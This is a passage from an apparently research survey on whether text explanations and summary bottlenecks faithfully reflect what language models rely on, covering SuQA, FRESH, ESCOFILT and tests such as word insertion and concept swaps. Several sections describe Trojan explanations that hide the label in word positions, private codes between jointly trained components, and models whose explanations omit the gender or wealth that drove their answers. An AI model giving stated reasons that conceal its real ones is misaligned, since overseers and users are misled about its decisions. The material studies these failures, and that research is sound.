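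The paper prints the formula without the minus sign. Minimizing that version would make the human explanations less likely.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, which needs correct answers but no human explanations. For each question, the summarizer generates one explanation by always taking the most probable word and a second by sampling, for variety. If the first gets a reward of 0.6 and the second gets 0.7, training makes the second more likely, but if the second gets only 0.5, training makes it less likely. The researchers kept L_ML in the total loss with a weight of 0.1 to keep the summaries similar to human ones.

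Nine separate rewards make up the score:

| Reward | When it is high |
|---|---|
| Compression | The explanation is much shorter than the paragraphs |
| Abstractiveness | It uses word sequences that the paragraphs don't contain |
| Relevance | Its individual words do occur in the paragraphs |
| Question coverage | It contains the words of the question |
| Answer accuracy | The question-answering module gets the right answer from it |
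| Answer present | It contains the correct answer word for word (1 or 0) |
| Acceptability | A model trained to judge grammar accepts it |
| Low noise | The summarizer gave it a reasonable probability (1 or 0) |
| Well-formedness | It has no repetition, overlong word, opening pronoun or missing full stop (1 or 0) |

Inoue and colleagues combine the rewards using their geometric mean, which multiplies N numbers and takes the Nth root. For rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the product is 0.216 and its cube root is 0.6, close to the ordinary average of 0.63. If the third reward is 0 instead, the ordinary average is still 0.5, so a short, fluent summary could score well without containing the answer. The geometric mean is 0, so an explanation has to satisfy every criterion at least a little.

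The paper defines well-formedness backwards, giving 1 to explanations with a fault and 0 to the rest. Under a geometric mean, every explanation without a fault would then score 0 overall, so the intended values must be the reverse.

### Shorter summaries and slightly worse answers

The main comparison is with an extractive version of the same system, trained to reproduce the sentences people had marked as evidence. Compression is the length of the paragraphs divided by the length of the explanation. For sufficiency, five crowdworkers read each of 200 explanations with its question and judged whether they could answer the question from the explanation alone. A worker's judgment counted as "no" if they gave the wrong answer.

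| System | Compression | Sufficient explanations (%) | F1 of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summarizer, three full paragraphs | 1.0 | – | 64.2 |
| Extractive summaries | 4.2 | 70.0 | 69.4 |
| SuQA without reinforcement learning | 11.2 | 71.5 | 65.6 |
| SuQA | 12.2 | 72.5 | 67.6 |

SuQA's summaries are about a third as long as the extracts (a compression rate 2.9 times higher). The 2.5-point gain in sufficiency could easily be chance, since it amounts to 145 sufficient explanations instead of 140, especially as the workers agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.3).

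Answer F1 fell by 1.8 points, which Inoue and colleagues do not consider significant. With a stronger question-answering model, it fell by 4.7 points, from 71.5 with extracts to 66.8 with SuQA's shorter summaries. That model scored 70.7 when it read the full paragraphs.

The researchers interpret the results more favourably for SuQA. The module sometimes answered correctly from an explanation that the workers had judged insufficient, in 27 of the 151 correct answers with extracts and 17 of the 145 with SuQA. In these cases it had presumably used a clue that people wouldn't accept as a reason, and shorter summaries contain fewer such clues. If an answer counts only when its explanation is also sufficient, SuQA scores 63.7 against 60.5 for extracts, and 60.4 against 59.4 with the stronger model.

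Summaries in new words could do much better than this. The workers found 90% of those written by people sufficient, compared with 72% of the extracts made up of evidence sentences that people had marked. All the marked extracts that failed contained the answer but relied on something outside the extract, such as the name that a pronoun referred to.

A few human examples made a large difference. Without any annotated explanations, the workers judged 55% of the summaries sufficient. With 298 annotated explanations, they judged 66% sufficient, and compression was 1.3 times higher. Each percentage is based on only 100 explanations, but a gain of 11 points is less likely to be due to chance than one of 2.5. Training on news was just as important, since F1 dropped from 67.6 to 54.3 without it.

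They also examined 30 of SuQA's insufficient explanations. Thirteen lacked the answer, others lacked a link between two facts, and five were actually sufficient. One gave an invented release year for a game called Icehouse pieces, 1996 instead of 1987, which made it impossible to tell whether that game or its rival came first.

This sample probably understates how often the summarizer invents facts. The workers didn't see the paragraphs, so they would have passed a summary as sufficient even if it contained a serious error, as long as it led them to the right answer. One successful example contains a harmless error. The summary gives the Finnish footballer Kalle Mäkinen's nickname as Sergio Ramos, but in the source it is just "Sergio", after Ramos.

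### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

Jain and colleagues describe FRESH as faithful by construction, and Inoue and colleagues make the same claim for SuQA. The argument has two premises:

1. The predictor receives only the summary.
2. The reasoning behind the answer therefore lies in the summary.

The conclusion is that anyone who reads the summary knows why the system gave its answer.

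The first premise is true of both systems, except that the predictor also sees the question, and it is useful in practice. If a bank's predictor receives only a summary of a loan application, and the summary doesn't mention the applicant's postcode, the bank can show that the predictor never had the postcode. The bank couldn't show this with a joint model, because the model's label can depend on anything in the input.

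The second premise claims more than the first supports, because a text can determine an answer without showing how the predictor used the text to reach it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they don't clearly understand how their classifier uses a snippet, and SuQA's explanations list facts without showing how the module combines them. In the 17 cases above, the module even reached the right answer from a summary that people found insufficient.

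The more serious gap is in the summarizer, which has read the question and all three paragraphs. It may work out the answer itself and then write a summary that merely states it. For the question about Charlie Rowe, it could write "Charlie Rowe plays Billy Costa in a film based on Northern Lights." This summary is short and grammatical, repeats the question's words and contains the correct answer. It should do well on all nine of SuQA's rewards, and a crowdworker would call it sufficient. But it omits the film's title, *The Golden Compass*, which is the only link between the actor and the novel, so the summarizer must have made that connection instead of the predictor.

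SuQA's real summary did name the film. Training on human explanations, which spell out the intermediate steps, is mainly what encourages such summaries. The rewards alone don't require them, and one directly rewards the summarizer for including the correct answer.

### Selectors that have already decided

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows that extractive summarizers have the same problem, even though they can only copy, and describes two ways it can arise.

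In a Trojan explanation, the choice of words encodes the answer in a way that readers don't notice. For example, the summarizer could select words near the beginning of a review when it classifies the review as negative, and words near the end when it classifies it as positive. The predictor can then use the position of the words alone, while readers look at their meaning.

According to *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), a summarizer and predictor that are trained together can encode the label in the position of a single selected word. This requires only as many positions as there are labels. For example, selecting word 1 could mean "negative" and selecting word 2 "positive". When training penalizes long selections, as it did for the beer reviews, this code is the best solution because it gives perfect predictions from the shortest possible summary.

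Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether existing systems leave such traces. They trained another classifier to guess a system's prediction from the *positions* of the selected words, without the words. On IMDB reviews, where random guessing gives 50%, it was right 69% of the time for the method of Lei and colleagues and 54% for FRESH. The positions contained information about the label, although this doesn't prove that the predictor used it. Training the components separately, as FRESH does, seems to have helped on IMDB, but on a set of medical articles the classifier was right more often for FRESH than for the method of Lei and colleagues.

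The other problem is harder to spot because the selected words look reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate it with an invented review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the summarizer has learned that films about Iran get bad reviews. It predicts "negative" because of "Iran" but selects "disappointed", the word a person would have marked.

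"Disappointed" is weak evidence by itself, since people also write "not disappointed". Suppose 60 of every 100 reviews containing the word are negative. If the summarizer includes the word only after classifying the review as negative, the predictor will learn in training that the word almost always goes with a negative label, and will rely on it completely. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the label, but a reader of the summary would blame an innocent mistake about one word. The label of the boat review could depend on "boat" in the same way.

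The summary is therefore "faithful by construction" to the predictor, because it is the predictor's complete input. This does not extend to the whole system that users deal with, because the summary may not show what the summarizer did with the text.

A summary can justify an answer if it contains true facts from which the answer follows, no matter which component determined that answer. A reader can look up *The Golden Compass* and confirm both of SuQA's sentences. But this kind of justification doesn't help someone predict how the system will treat the next film about Iran.

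### Keeping the decision out of the summarizer

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, people may understand a selected passage either as a summary, made before anyone decided on an answer, or as evidence, chosen afterwards to support the answer. If the summarizer was trained on the task itself, neither reading is guaranteed to be correct, and the remedy is different for each.

To get a true summary, the designer can withhold the question and the labels from the summarizer, so that it has no answer to pass on. But the summary must then keep whatever any later question might require. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this was hard to achieve and knew of no selection system that had done it.

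To get trustworthy evidence, Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order called predict-select-verify. The predictor labels the full text, the selector picks a passage to support that label, and the predictor then confirms that it gives the passage the same label. This prevents the selector from influencing the label and doesn't reduce accuracy. However, the predictor no longer answers from the summary alone, and they claim only that the passage supports the decision, not that it includes everything the decision was based on.

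The SuQA paper suggests a change in the same direction. Because the most common fault in the summaries was a missing answer, it proposes that the question-answering module first predict candidate answers from the paragraphs and pass them to the summarizer. More summaries would then contain an answer, but the summarizer would be writing to support answers it had already been given.

They also regret training the question-answering module separately and suggest optimizing both components together. The existing version may be safer. The module's parameters stayed fixed during the reinforcement learning, so the two components could not develop a private code, and the summarizer had to use language that the module could already handle. The summarizer could still state the answer outright, but a reader would be able to see that.

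Another option is to look for hidden codes afterwards. The EVAL-X metrics use an independent model to test whether an explanation's content supports the label, but *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that they can fail. The researchers built explanations purely to encode a label, by picking words associated with it. On film reviews, the independent model recovered the label from ten such words 83.7% of the time, so the metrics didn't flag these explanations. Perturbation tests, which change the source and measure how the answer changes, avoid some of this difficulty because they don't depend on recognizing the code.

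### How strict "alone" has to be

Every predictor uses some information besides the summary. SuQA's module, for example, also receives the question and has a good deal of general knowledge in its parameters. A workable rule is that the predictor may have no information about the particular case that the reader doesn't have. The question is allowed because the reader knows it too. ESCOFILT, Pugoy and Kao's recommender, comes close to meeting this rule but fails.

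ESCOFILT predicts how many stars a user will give a product. To summarize a product, it collects all the sentences from its reviews, uses BERT to turn each one into a list of 1,024 numbers, and sorts the sentences into groups of similar ones, with 40% as many groups as sentences. It then takes the sentence closest to the centre of each group. These sentences form the summary, and the average of their lists represents the product in the prediction, so Pugoy and Kao say that the summary both represents and explains the product. ESCOFILT summarizes each user in the same way, from the reviews they wrote.

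The grouping doesn't use the star ratings, and the product's summary is the same for every user. The summarizer therefore can't first predict a rating and then pick sentences to match it, so ESCOFILT avoids the problem of the Iran review.

But the summary is only part of what the predictor receives:

product features = (summary numbers × learned weights + learned constants) + product vector

The product vector is another list of numbers, which the system learns from past ratings, and each user has a vector too. Neither vector corresponds to any text. If the summary contributes −0.2 to some feature and the product vector contributes 0.9, the result is 0.7, but the reader sees only the lukewarm summary. The product could get a high predicted rating for reasons that don't appear in the summary.

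Pugoy and Kao compared ESCOFILT with versions that lacked the summaries for users, products or both. All of these predicted less accurately, so the summaries do contribute. None of the versions removed the rating-based vectors instead, which would be necessary to test whether the summaries are enough on their own. Two judges ranked ESCOFILT's explanations as the most helpful of three kinds for about 83% of products, but they judged the texts, not how the texts contributed to the predictions.

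The summaries are also long. A product with 100 sentences of reviews gets a 40-sentence summary, and averaging those 40 sentences into one list of numbers obscures the meaning of each one.

Other systems also base their predictions on more than the text. *Explanation Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes image classifiers that predict a label from text they have generated about the picture, and states that one can naturally read this text as the reason for the prediction. In the main version, however, the classifier also receives numerical features of the image. The recommender in *TEARS* (2024) writes a summary of each user's tastes, which the user can edit, and combines it with a representation learned by a conventional recommender. Users can test whether the summary matters by editing it. If deleting "likes horror films" removes horror films from the list, the summary had an effect, though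 other recommendations may still come from the learned representation, which users can't read.

In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also base recommendations on written user profiles so that people can control the result. Their framework adds this text bottleneck to existing recommenders.

### Predicting from a summary that never saw the question

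*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a system that predicts whether a student will answer a new question correctly. One language model reads the student's earlier questions and answers and summarizes what the student knows. Another receives this summary and the new question, and predicts "yes" or "no". The system meets the strict rule and also hides the new question from the summarizer, so the summarizer can't decide the prediction in advance.

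Training can still shape the summaries. The summarizer's reward depends on how accurately the predictor reconstructs past answers and predicts new ones, minus a penalty for length. The reward can also favor particular content, such as a section on the student's misconceptions. When the predictor is a fixed, general-purpose language model, as in the case study, the summaries are unlikely to become a private code, for the same reason as in SuQA.

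Producing the summary is the difficult part, as with the sentences in the table above. Berthon and van der Schaar created artificial students with known skills and misconceptions. Given a correct description of a student, GPT-4o predicted the student's answers with 98% accuracy. Ordinary summaries captured general skills but often missed the misconceptions. On the artificial students and two sets of real ones, the method's accuracy was competitive with that of 14 established methods, most of which represent the student as numbers.

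Researchers can also compare the summary of an artificial student with the student's actual abilities, which they can rarely do for a real person. One student had mastered addition, subtraction and multiplication but not division. This student also failed whenever a 6 was involved or a number was negative, and forgot to carry in addition. The summary correctly mentioned division, negative numbers and trouble with multiplying by 6. But it wrongly listed subtraction and multiplying by 7 as weaknesses, and described the student as excellent at addition.

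Some of these errors might hardly affect the predictions. A student who fails with negative numbers will get many subtractions wrong, so "weak at subtraction" predicts the same mistakes. But a teacher who acted on that summary would drill the wrong skill. The summary can describe exactly what the predictor received and still be wrong about the student.

Rewarding useful summaries can also lead a model to condense less. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), a model earns a reward when its summary of a passage lets another model answer questions about the passage. In the training runs where the reward rose, the summaries grew longer and closer to the original wording, although the model never copied a whole passage. Without some pressure against it, including everything is the easiest way to prepare for unknown questions. Penalizing improbable wording instead of length greatly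 reduced this drift toward the original text.

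## Faithfulness to the text and faithfulness to the model

The summary of the artificial student showed what the prediction was based on but was wrong about the student. These two kinds of accuracy are easy to confuse because researchers call both faithfulness. In summarization research, a faithful summary is usually one that agrees with the document. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses the word in this sense and classifies the models' reasoning separately, because two models can produce identical unfaithful summaries through different reasoning.

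Calling agreement with the text *factual consistency* and reserving *faithfulness* for agreement with the target model avoids confusing the two. *Plausibility* is separate from both.

Suppose the reviewer of the boat film had added a last line, "4/10", and the classifier labels a review negative whenever it contains a score below 5, ignoring everything else. Summaries of the review can then combine the two kinds of accuracy in four ways:

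| | True to the classifier | False to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True to the review | "The reviewer gives the film 4 out of 10." | "The reviewer found the story confusing and dull." |
| False to the review | "The reviewer thinks even 4/10 is too generous." | "The reviewer could not stand the two leads." |

A summary of a review contains no claim about a classifier until somebody presents it as the reason for the label. Readers will then assume that the label depended on whatever the summary mentions. The summary about a generous score invents an opinion but points to the right cause, because deleting the score changes the label. The summary about the dull story describes the review correctly, but deleting the complaints about the plot would not change the label.

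Most people would probably find the dull story the most plausible reason for a negative label. The invented complaint about the leads would also convince anyone who hadn't read the review.

### Two classifiers and one summary

The summary about the dull story would be faithful to a different classifier. Let classifier A label the review negative because of the complaints about the plot, and classifier B because it contains "4/10". A summarizer that sees only the review and the label receives the same input in both cases. With x for the review, g for the summarizer, and f_A and f_B for the classifiers:

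f_A(x) = f_B(x) = negative

g(x, f_A(x)) = g(x, f_B(x))

A summary that attributes the prediction to the plot is wrong about B, and one that attributes it to the score is wrong about A. A summary that cites both includes a reason that each classifier didn't use. "Something in the review was negative" is true of both classifiers but doesn't identify what led either one to its prediction. A summarizer that picks its words at random may write two different summaries, but the difference will have nothing to do with the classifiers.

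This proves that no summarizer restricted to the text and the label can be faithful to every classifier. The proof's one premise is that no informative explanation fits both A and B, which holds if a faithful explanation must leave out things that made no difference. The proof doesn't show that the summary is wrong about any particular classifier. If most trained classifiers respond to complaints, a summarizer that always cites the complaints will usually be right, but only testing the classifiers would show whether they do. The summary can still justify the label, because the plot is a reason to call the review negative.

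The proof no longer applies if the summarizer can query the model. It could delete "4/10" and run both classifiers again. B's label changes and A's doesn't, so the summarizer can write a different summary for each. But any two classifiers that give the same labels for all its queries will still get the same summary. For example, a classifier C might use low scores only in reviews that mention a boat. Deleting the score changes the label for both B and C, and the summarizer can tell them apart only if it also tries deleting the mention of the boat.

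The summarizer must also use what it finds, and *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes a procedure for this. A language model lists the concrete claims in its draft explanation, notes the source of support for each, and tests the doubtful ones by running the target model on edited inputs. If a less direct method contradicts the results of these tests, the test results take priority. Merely asking the language model whether its explanation sounded plausible did not make explanations more faithful.

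Examining a model's internals could distinguish even classifiers whose outputs match on every input. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) does something similar for images, using gradients to find the description that most influences the label. For a picture classified as a goldfish, the method identified the "glass aquarium" in the background, while the other methods gave plausible descriptions that had less influence on the label.

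A text written from a model's internals still needs checking. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the check must be able to refute the text, and so must not depend on it. It proposes scoring such texts by how many correct predictions they yield about the model's behaviour under changed conditions.

Some systems give the summarizer only indirect access to the target model. Like the CLPsych team that used SHAP, they compute importance scores for the model and ask a language model to put them into words. In the credit-risk system that *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines, the language model receives only the four most important factors. These carry 72.3% of the total importance on average, so the language model lacks more than a quarter of the evidence. The scores themselves are also open to dispute, since the feature that LIME,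 another common method, ranked first came eleventh under SHAP.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) compares such texts with the SHAP scores they are based on. Every language model reported at least 90% of the feature values correctly, but when nothing in the instructions seemed to support a decision against the person, a model might invent a reason. This comparison again measures factual consistency, with a table of scores as the source, so a text that accurately repeats a mistake in the scores would pass.

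### What Jacovi and Goldberg ask of an explanation

For Jacovi and Goldberg, a faithful interpretation accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They admit that this leaves open what a reasoning process is and how to compare two of them. Researchers had been answering with tests of their own, and Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind those tests:

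- *The model assumption.* Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. An explanation method is therefore unfaithful if it explains two such models differently.
- *The prediction assumption.* On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Similar inputs with similar outputs should therefore get similar explanations.
- *The linearity assumption.* Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. This is the basis for testing an explanation by deleting the parts it marks as important.

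The model assumption rules out different explanations only for models that make the same decisions on every input. This is consistent with the argument about A and B, because they agree on this one review but would disagree if somebody deleted the score. The assumption is doubtful even for models that always agree, since two programs can sort every list into the same order by different procedures.

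The linearity assumption fails for phrases as simple as "not disappointed", where the effect of each word depends on the other. Jacovi and Goldberg were describing the field's practice when they listed all three assumptions, without endorsing them.

Their advice on testing is stricter than most practice in fact-checking. They say tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality, because people judge plausibility. The tests also should not compare explanations with correct labels, because a method should be able to explain a model's mistakes too. This rules out both ROUGE scores against journalists' texts and readers' ratings as evidence of faithfulness.

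An explanation can also help people do a task without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although none of the highlighting shows what the model relied on.

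Because an explanation leaves things out, a determined critic can always find an input for which it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore consider it unproductive to keep proving that methods are not strictly faithful. They ask for a graded standard, under which a method might be faithful enough for only some models and tasks, or only some kinds of input. For example, a summarizer for film reviews might be reliable only for reviews without a score, and a user who knew this could decide when to trust it.

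Somebody still has to decide what the grade measures. Shanklin and colleagues show that tests of selected words or importance scores differ in which comparisons they make, which response they count in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. In their view, the setting has to justify these choices. In the United States, for example, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined one bank's proposed procedure for choosing those reasons and found that the legal setting supported some of the procedure's choices and left others unresolved.

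### Planting a cause and looking for it in the explanation

Nobody knows in advance which words a large model relied on, so researchers change the input in a way that changes the answer. They then know one thing that affected the answer and can check whether the explanation mentions it.

Atanasova and colleagues, who ran the insertion test with the "blue suit", trained an editor to find words that change the label. For each input, it tried four insertions at each of four positions. They also tried random adjectives and adverbs. With both methods, they found insertions that changed the label without appearing in the new explanation for 31% to 37% of e-SNLI test cases, 49% to 59% in a set of common-sense questions and 43% to 52% in ComVE, depending on how they trained the model. A longer search would have found more, so these figures don't measure the overall rate of unfaithful explanations.

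An inserted word may also change the label indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the sentence. Atanasova and colleagues still expect the explanation to mention the word, because inserting it changed the label.

Their other test turns the explanation into a new input. They asked a model whether people talking outside a building are "having a chat before going into the work building". It answered "neutral" and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. The researchers then asked whether "People are talking" implies "They are having a chat", and the model answered that it does, so the stated reason can't have been enough for the original label. A better reason would have been that nobody knows where the people are going next.

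They could build such a pair for 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI cases. The label changed for about a fifth of those.

#### Mentioning what matters more often than what doesn't

A model could pass the insertion test every time by repeating its whole input as the explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, therefore test whether explanations mention influential words *more often* than unimportant ones. They also measure how far each insertion shifts the model's probabilities. The original test counts a change from 49% to 51% because the label flips, but ignores a change from 1% to 49%. The new measure of a shift is the total variation distance:

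TVD = ½ × Σ |probability of a label before − probability after|

If inserting a word lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.9 to 0.2 and raises that of "positive" from 0.1 to 0.8, the total variation distance (TVD) is ½ × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. The final score is the correlation, over many insertions, between TVD and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. A score of 0 means that the mentions don't indicate which words mattered.

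The two tests can disagree completely. The table shows results for Llama 2 70B, the largest model in the study, when it explained its answers after giving them.

| Dataset | Explanations that fail the insertion test (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 29.3 | 0.41 |
| ECQA (common-sense questions) | 24.1 | 0.08 |
| ComVE (spotting nonsense) | 70.0 | 0.17 |

The ECQA explanations score best on the insertion test and worst on the correlation. They tend to be long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not those words affected the prediction. Long summaries have the same advantage on the insertion test. A 40-sentence extract from a product's reviews would contain many inserted words just because of its length.

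Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, repeated the work with 75 models and 20,000 insertions for each dataset. Larger models within a family produced more faithful explanations, but even large ones had striking failures. In one example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was given a text about a man sweeping the ground and a person entering a building, and was asked whether the man was outdoors. It assigned a 99.8% probability to the text leaving this open. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model assigned a 93.8% probability to the man being outdoors, and its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

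They also found that short explanations have an advantage under the correlation when few insertions change the answer. In ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's answer, so mentioning an unimportant word lowers the correlation more than leaving out an important one. To replace the correlation, they ask a model for explanations of several lengths and score how well the mentions separate the words that changed the answer from the rest.

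The trend with model size comes from everyday questions, where a capable model's actual reasons will often be ones people approve of. Siegel and colleagues warn that such tests could overestimate faithfulness when a model relies on something its explanations may conceal, such as a demographic bias.

#### Asking for an explanation that is easy to check

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models for explanations that led to a definite prediction. A model might list the words it needed to classify a film review, black them out itself, or edit the review so that it would get the opposite label. The researchers then gave the model the altered review in a new conversation. If the removed words were necessary, it should answer "unknown".

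No kind of explanation worked for every model and task. On the IMDB film reviews, edited reviews were the most faithful for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and blacked-out reviews for the larger Falcon model. Llama 2's word lists often passed on two other tasks but not on IMDB. Changing the wording of the request made little difference, so the poor results don't seem to come from one badly phrased prompt.

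An edit can pass the check without showing which change mattered. If a model rewrites the boat review with a clever plot and a score of 9/10, classifiers A and B will probably both label it positive, so the edit passes for both. The researchers asked for as few edits as possible, but they didn't check that every edit was necessary.

#### Changing a whole concept

Inserting a single word often makes a text unnatural, and people rarely explain a decision by pointing to an adjective. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) changes whole concepts instead. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 compared a man aged 54 and a woman aged 26 for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. With only the genders swapped, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

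For each concept in a question, they compare two numbers:

- CE, the causal effect, is how far the distribution of the model's answers moves when they change or remove the concept.
- EE, the explanation-implied effect, is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts. A language model writes the altered questions and identifies the concepts each explanation cites. Because most questions contain only a few concepts, a statistical model pools information across questions. The table gives average scores with 90% intervals, based on 30 questions per task.

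| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that invite social bias | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) |
| Medical exam questions | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |

All three models are now old, and the intervals overlap too much to rank them. The individual cases are more informative. In one question, a rich man checks an oven and a low-income man asks for help with measurements, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always chose "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help. The men's wealth had by far the largest effect on its answers, but none of its explanations mentioned wealth. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model cautious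 when a question mentions social groups.

They count an omission as a claim that the omitted concept had no effect. This is harsh on summaries, which have to leave things out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly objects that a reasoning trace isn't necessarily unfaithful just because it doesn't mention a hint. But a summary that has room for two reasons and leaves out the one with the largest effect still fails as an explanation.

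### Whether these tests measure faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that all such tests compare a model's outputs with one another. The tests show whether a model is *self-consistent*, but they don't examine the computation behind the answer. Self-consistency doesn't establish faithfulness, because the answer and the explanation could come from different internal pathways that agree on every input anyone has tried.

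They compared eight tests from earlier studies, including both of Atanasova's, on 11 models and five tasks. The results differed widely. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on e-SNLI, between 1% and 65% of explanations passed, depending on the test. Such a range would be hard to explain if every test measured the same property, though some tests examined reasoning written before the answer and others examined explanations written after it.

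Parcalabescu and Frank also proposed CC-SHAP, a measure that doesn't require changing the input by hand. It uses SHAP to estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then takes the cosine similarity of the two sets of contributions, which is 1 when they match. On the three tasks in their main results, every model's average score was between −0.21 and 0.35. They call CC-SHAP a step towards the model's inner workings but still a measure of self-consistency. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) replaces SHAP with LIME, which is faster, and extends the comparison from about 100 examples to tens of thousands.

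How strong the objection is depends on whether an explanation describes the model's behaviour or the process that produced it. Deleting the score from a review directly tests a claim about behaviour, such as "Without the score of 4/10, the label would have been positive." Altering reviews cannot settle a claim about process, such as "The model noticed the score and then ignored the plot." A summary offered as an explanation usually implies only that its contents made a difference to the prediction, so tests of behaviour can refute it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) goes further and defines faithfulness itself in terms of behaviour, as how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs.

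Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because the next altered input might expose an inconsistency. Parcalabescu and Frank make this point about single explanations, and this is why most researchers report failure rates over many cases.

Researchers can check the tests themselves by building models whose reasons are known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) does this with altered models, including some for simple fact-checking. One version of a model might treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher, and another might treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons, so they are a working version of classifiers A and B. A good test should give a higher score to the explanation that matches the model's alteration.

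In November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still described faithfulness as "an open validation problem", because the tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

#### Models that change their answers between runs

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that Jacovi and Goldberg's three assumptions don't hold for large language models. The same model can give different answers to the same input, and its explanations can vary too. Comparing one run with an inserted word to one run without it is therefore poor evidence that the word had any effect.

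Suppose a model labels the boat review negative in 80% of runs, and a tester inserts a word that has no effect. One run before the insertion and one after it will give different labels 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). The explanation would then fail the test for omitting a word that made no difference. Parcalabescu and Frank saw this kind of instability in the older tests, whose pass rates varied considerably across three runs on the same examples.

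Researchers can deal with much of this. Matton and colleagues collect 50 responses to each question and compare the distributions. Siegel and colleagues make the model choose its most probable word every time. This removes the randomness, but the results describe the model only in that mode, and the version people use may not run that way.

Sensitivity to trivial changes is harder to deal with. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a model's answer, so an inserted adjective may have changed the label simply because the text was different, whatever the adjective meant. Testers could check for this by comparing the adjective's effect with that of harmless edits in the same place.

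Deletion also has a problem, because models may still predict a sentiment after every word that expresses one is removed. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this can itself show that an explanation is unfaithful, if the explanation attributed the label to the removed words.

They conclude that researchers should also ask whether an explanation helps people act, for example by giving a doctor arguments to weigh. But they add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still depends on faithfulness, which they think current tests can't establish.

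### Tests on summaries

Researchers have run deletion tests on explanations made of selected sentences, which are in effect extractive summaries. The studies that inserted words or changed concepts tested other kinds of free-text explanation. Atanasova and Siegel tested explanations of short questions and sentence pairs, and Matton tested models' explanations of multiple-choice answers. Madsen used film reviews, but the explanations were word lists and altered reviews.

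Two studies from 2026 come closer to the summaries of evidence in fact-checking. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that assesses possible cases of money laundering and cites evidence for its decisions. The researchers remove important evidence and check whether the explanation changes accordingly. The score on this test rose from 0.57 for a version that only retrieved evidence to 0.76 for one that also checked its explanations against altered cases. This shows that the explanations change with the evidence, but the score alone doesn't show that the decision depended on that evidence, because a separate summarizer would also stop citing a document that had been removed.

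*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tests the link between verdict and justification in both directions. Its model, LLaDA, can fill in missing text in any order, so the researchers could fix either the verdict or the justification and have the model generate the other. When they fixed a wrong verdict, the model generated a justification supporting it in half the cases, using faulty logic in 37% and invented facts in 13%. When they gave the model these corrupted justifications, its verdicts were correct 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when it received the justifications that people had written for the dataset.

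The model's verdict clearly depends on the justification when one is supplied. But when the model generates both, its verdict is fixed within the first few steps and the justification is filled in afterwards. The strong effect of a supplied justification therefore doesn't show that the model's own justification produced its verdict. The 97.1% is also unsurprising, because people wrote the supplied justifications to support the correct verdicts.

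An insertion test would need some adjusting for summaries. An extractive summary that copies a long sentence gets credit for every word in it, including an inserted word that the summarizer did not select individually. An abstractive summary may paraphrase that word and get no credit. Testers would have to compare meanings and allow for length, as the correlation test partly does.

They would also need a control: a summarizer that doesn't use the classifier. If the tester changes "4/10" to "9/10" in the boat review, a competent summarizer may well mention the new rating because it is important in the review. If the control mentions the influential changes just as often, a high test score shows only that the parts of the text that influence the classifier are also the parts a good summary would mention.

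## Whether an explanation helps predict the model's behaviour

The insertion tests check whether an explanation mentions a word that changed the label, but users often care more about what the model will do next. *Simulatability* is how well a person or model, called the *predictor*, can predict the target model's outputs after seeing an explanation.

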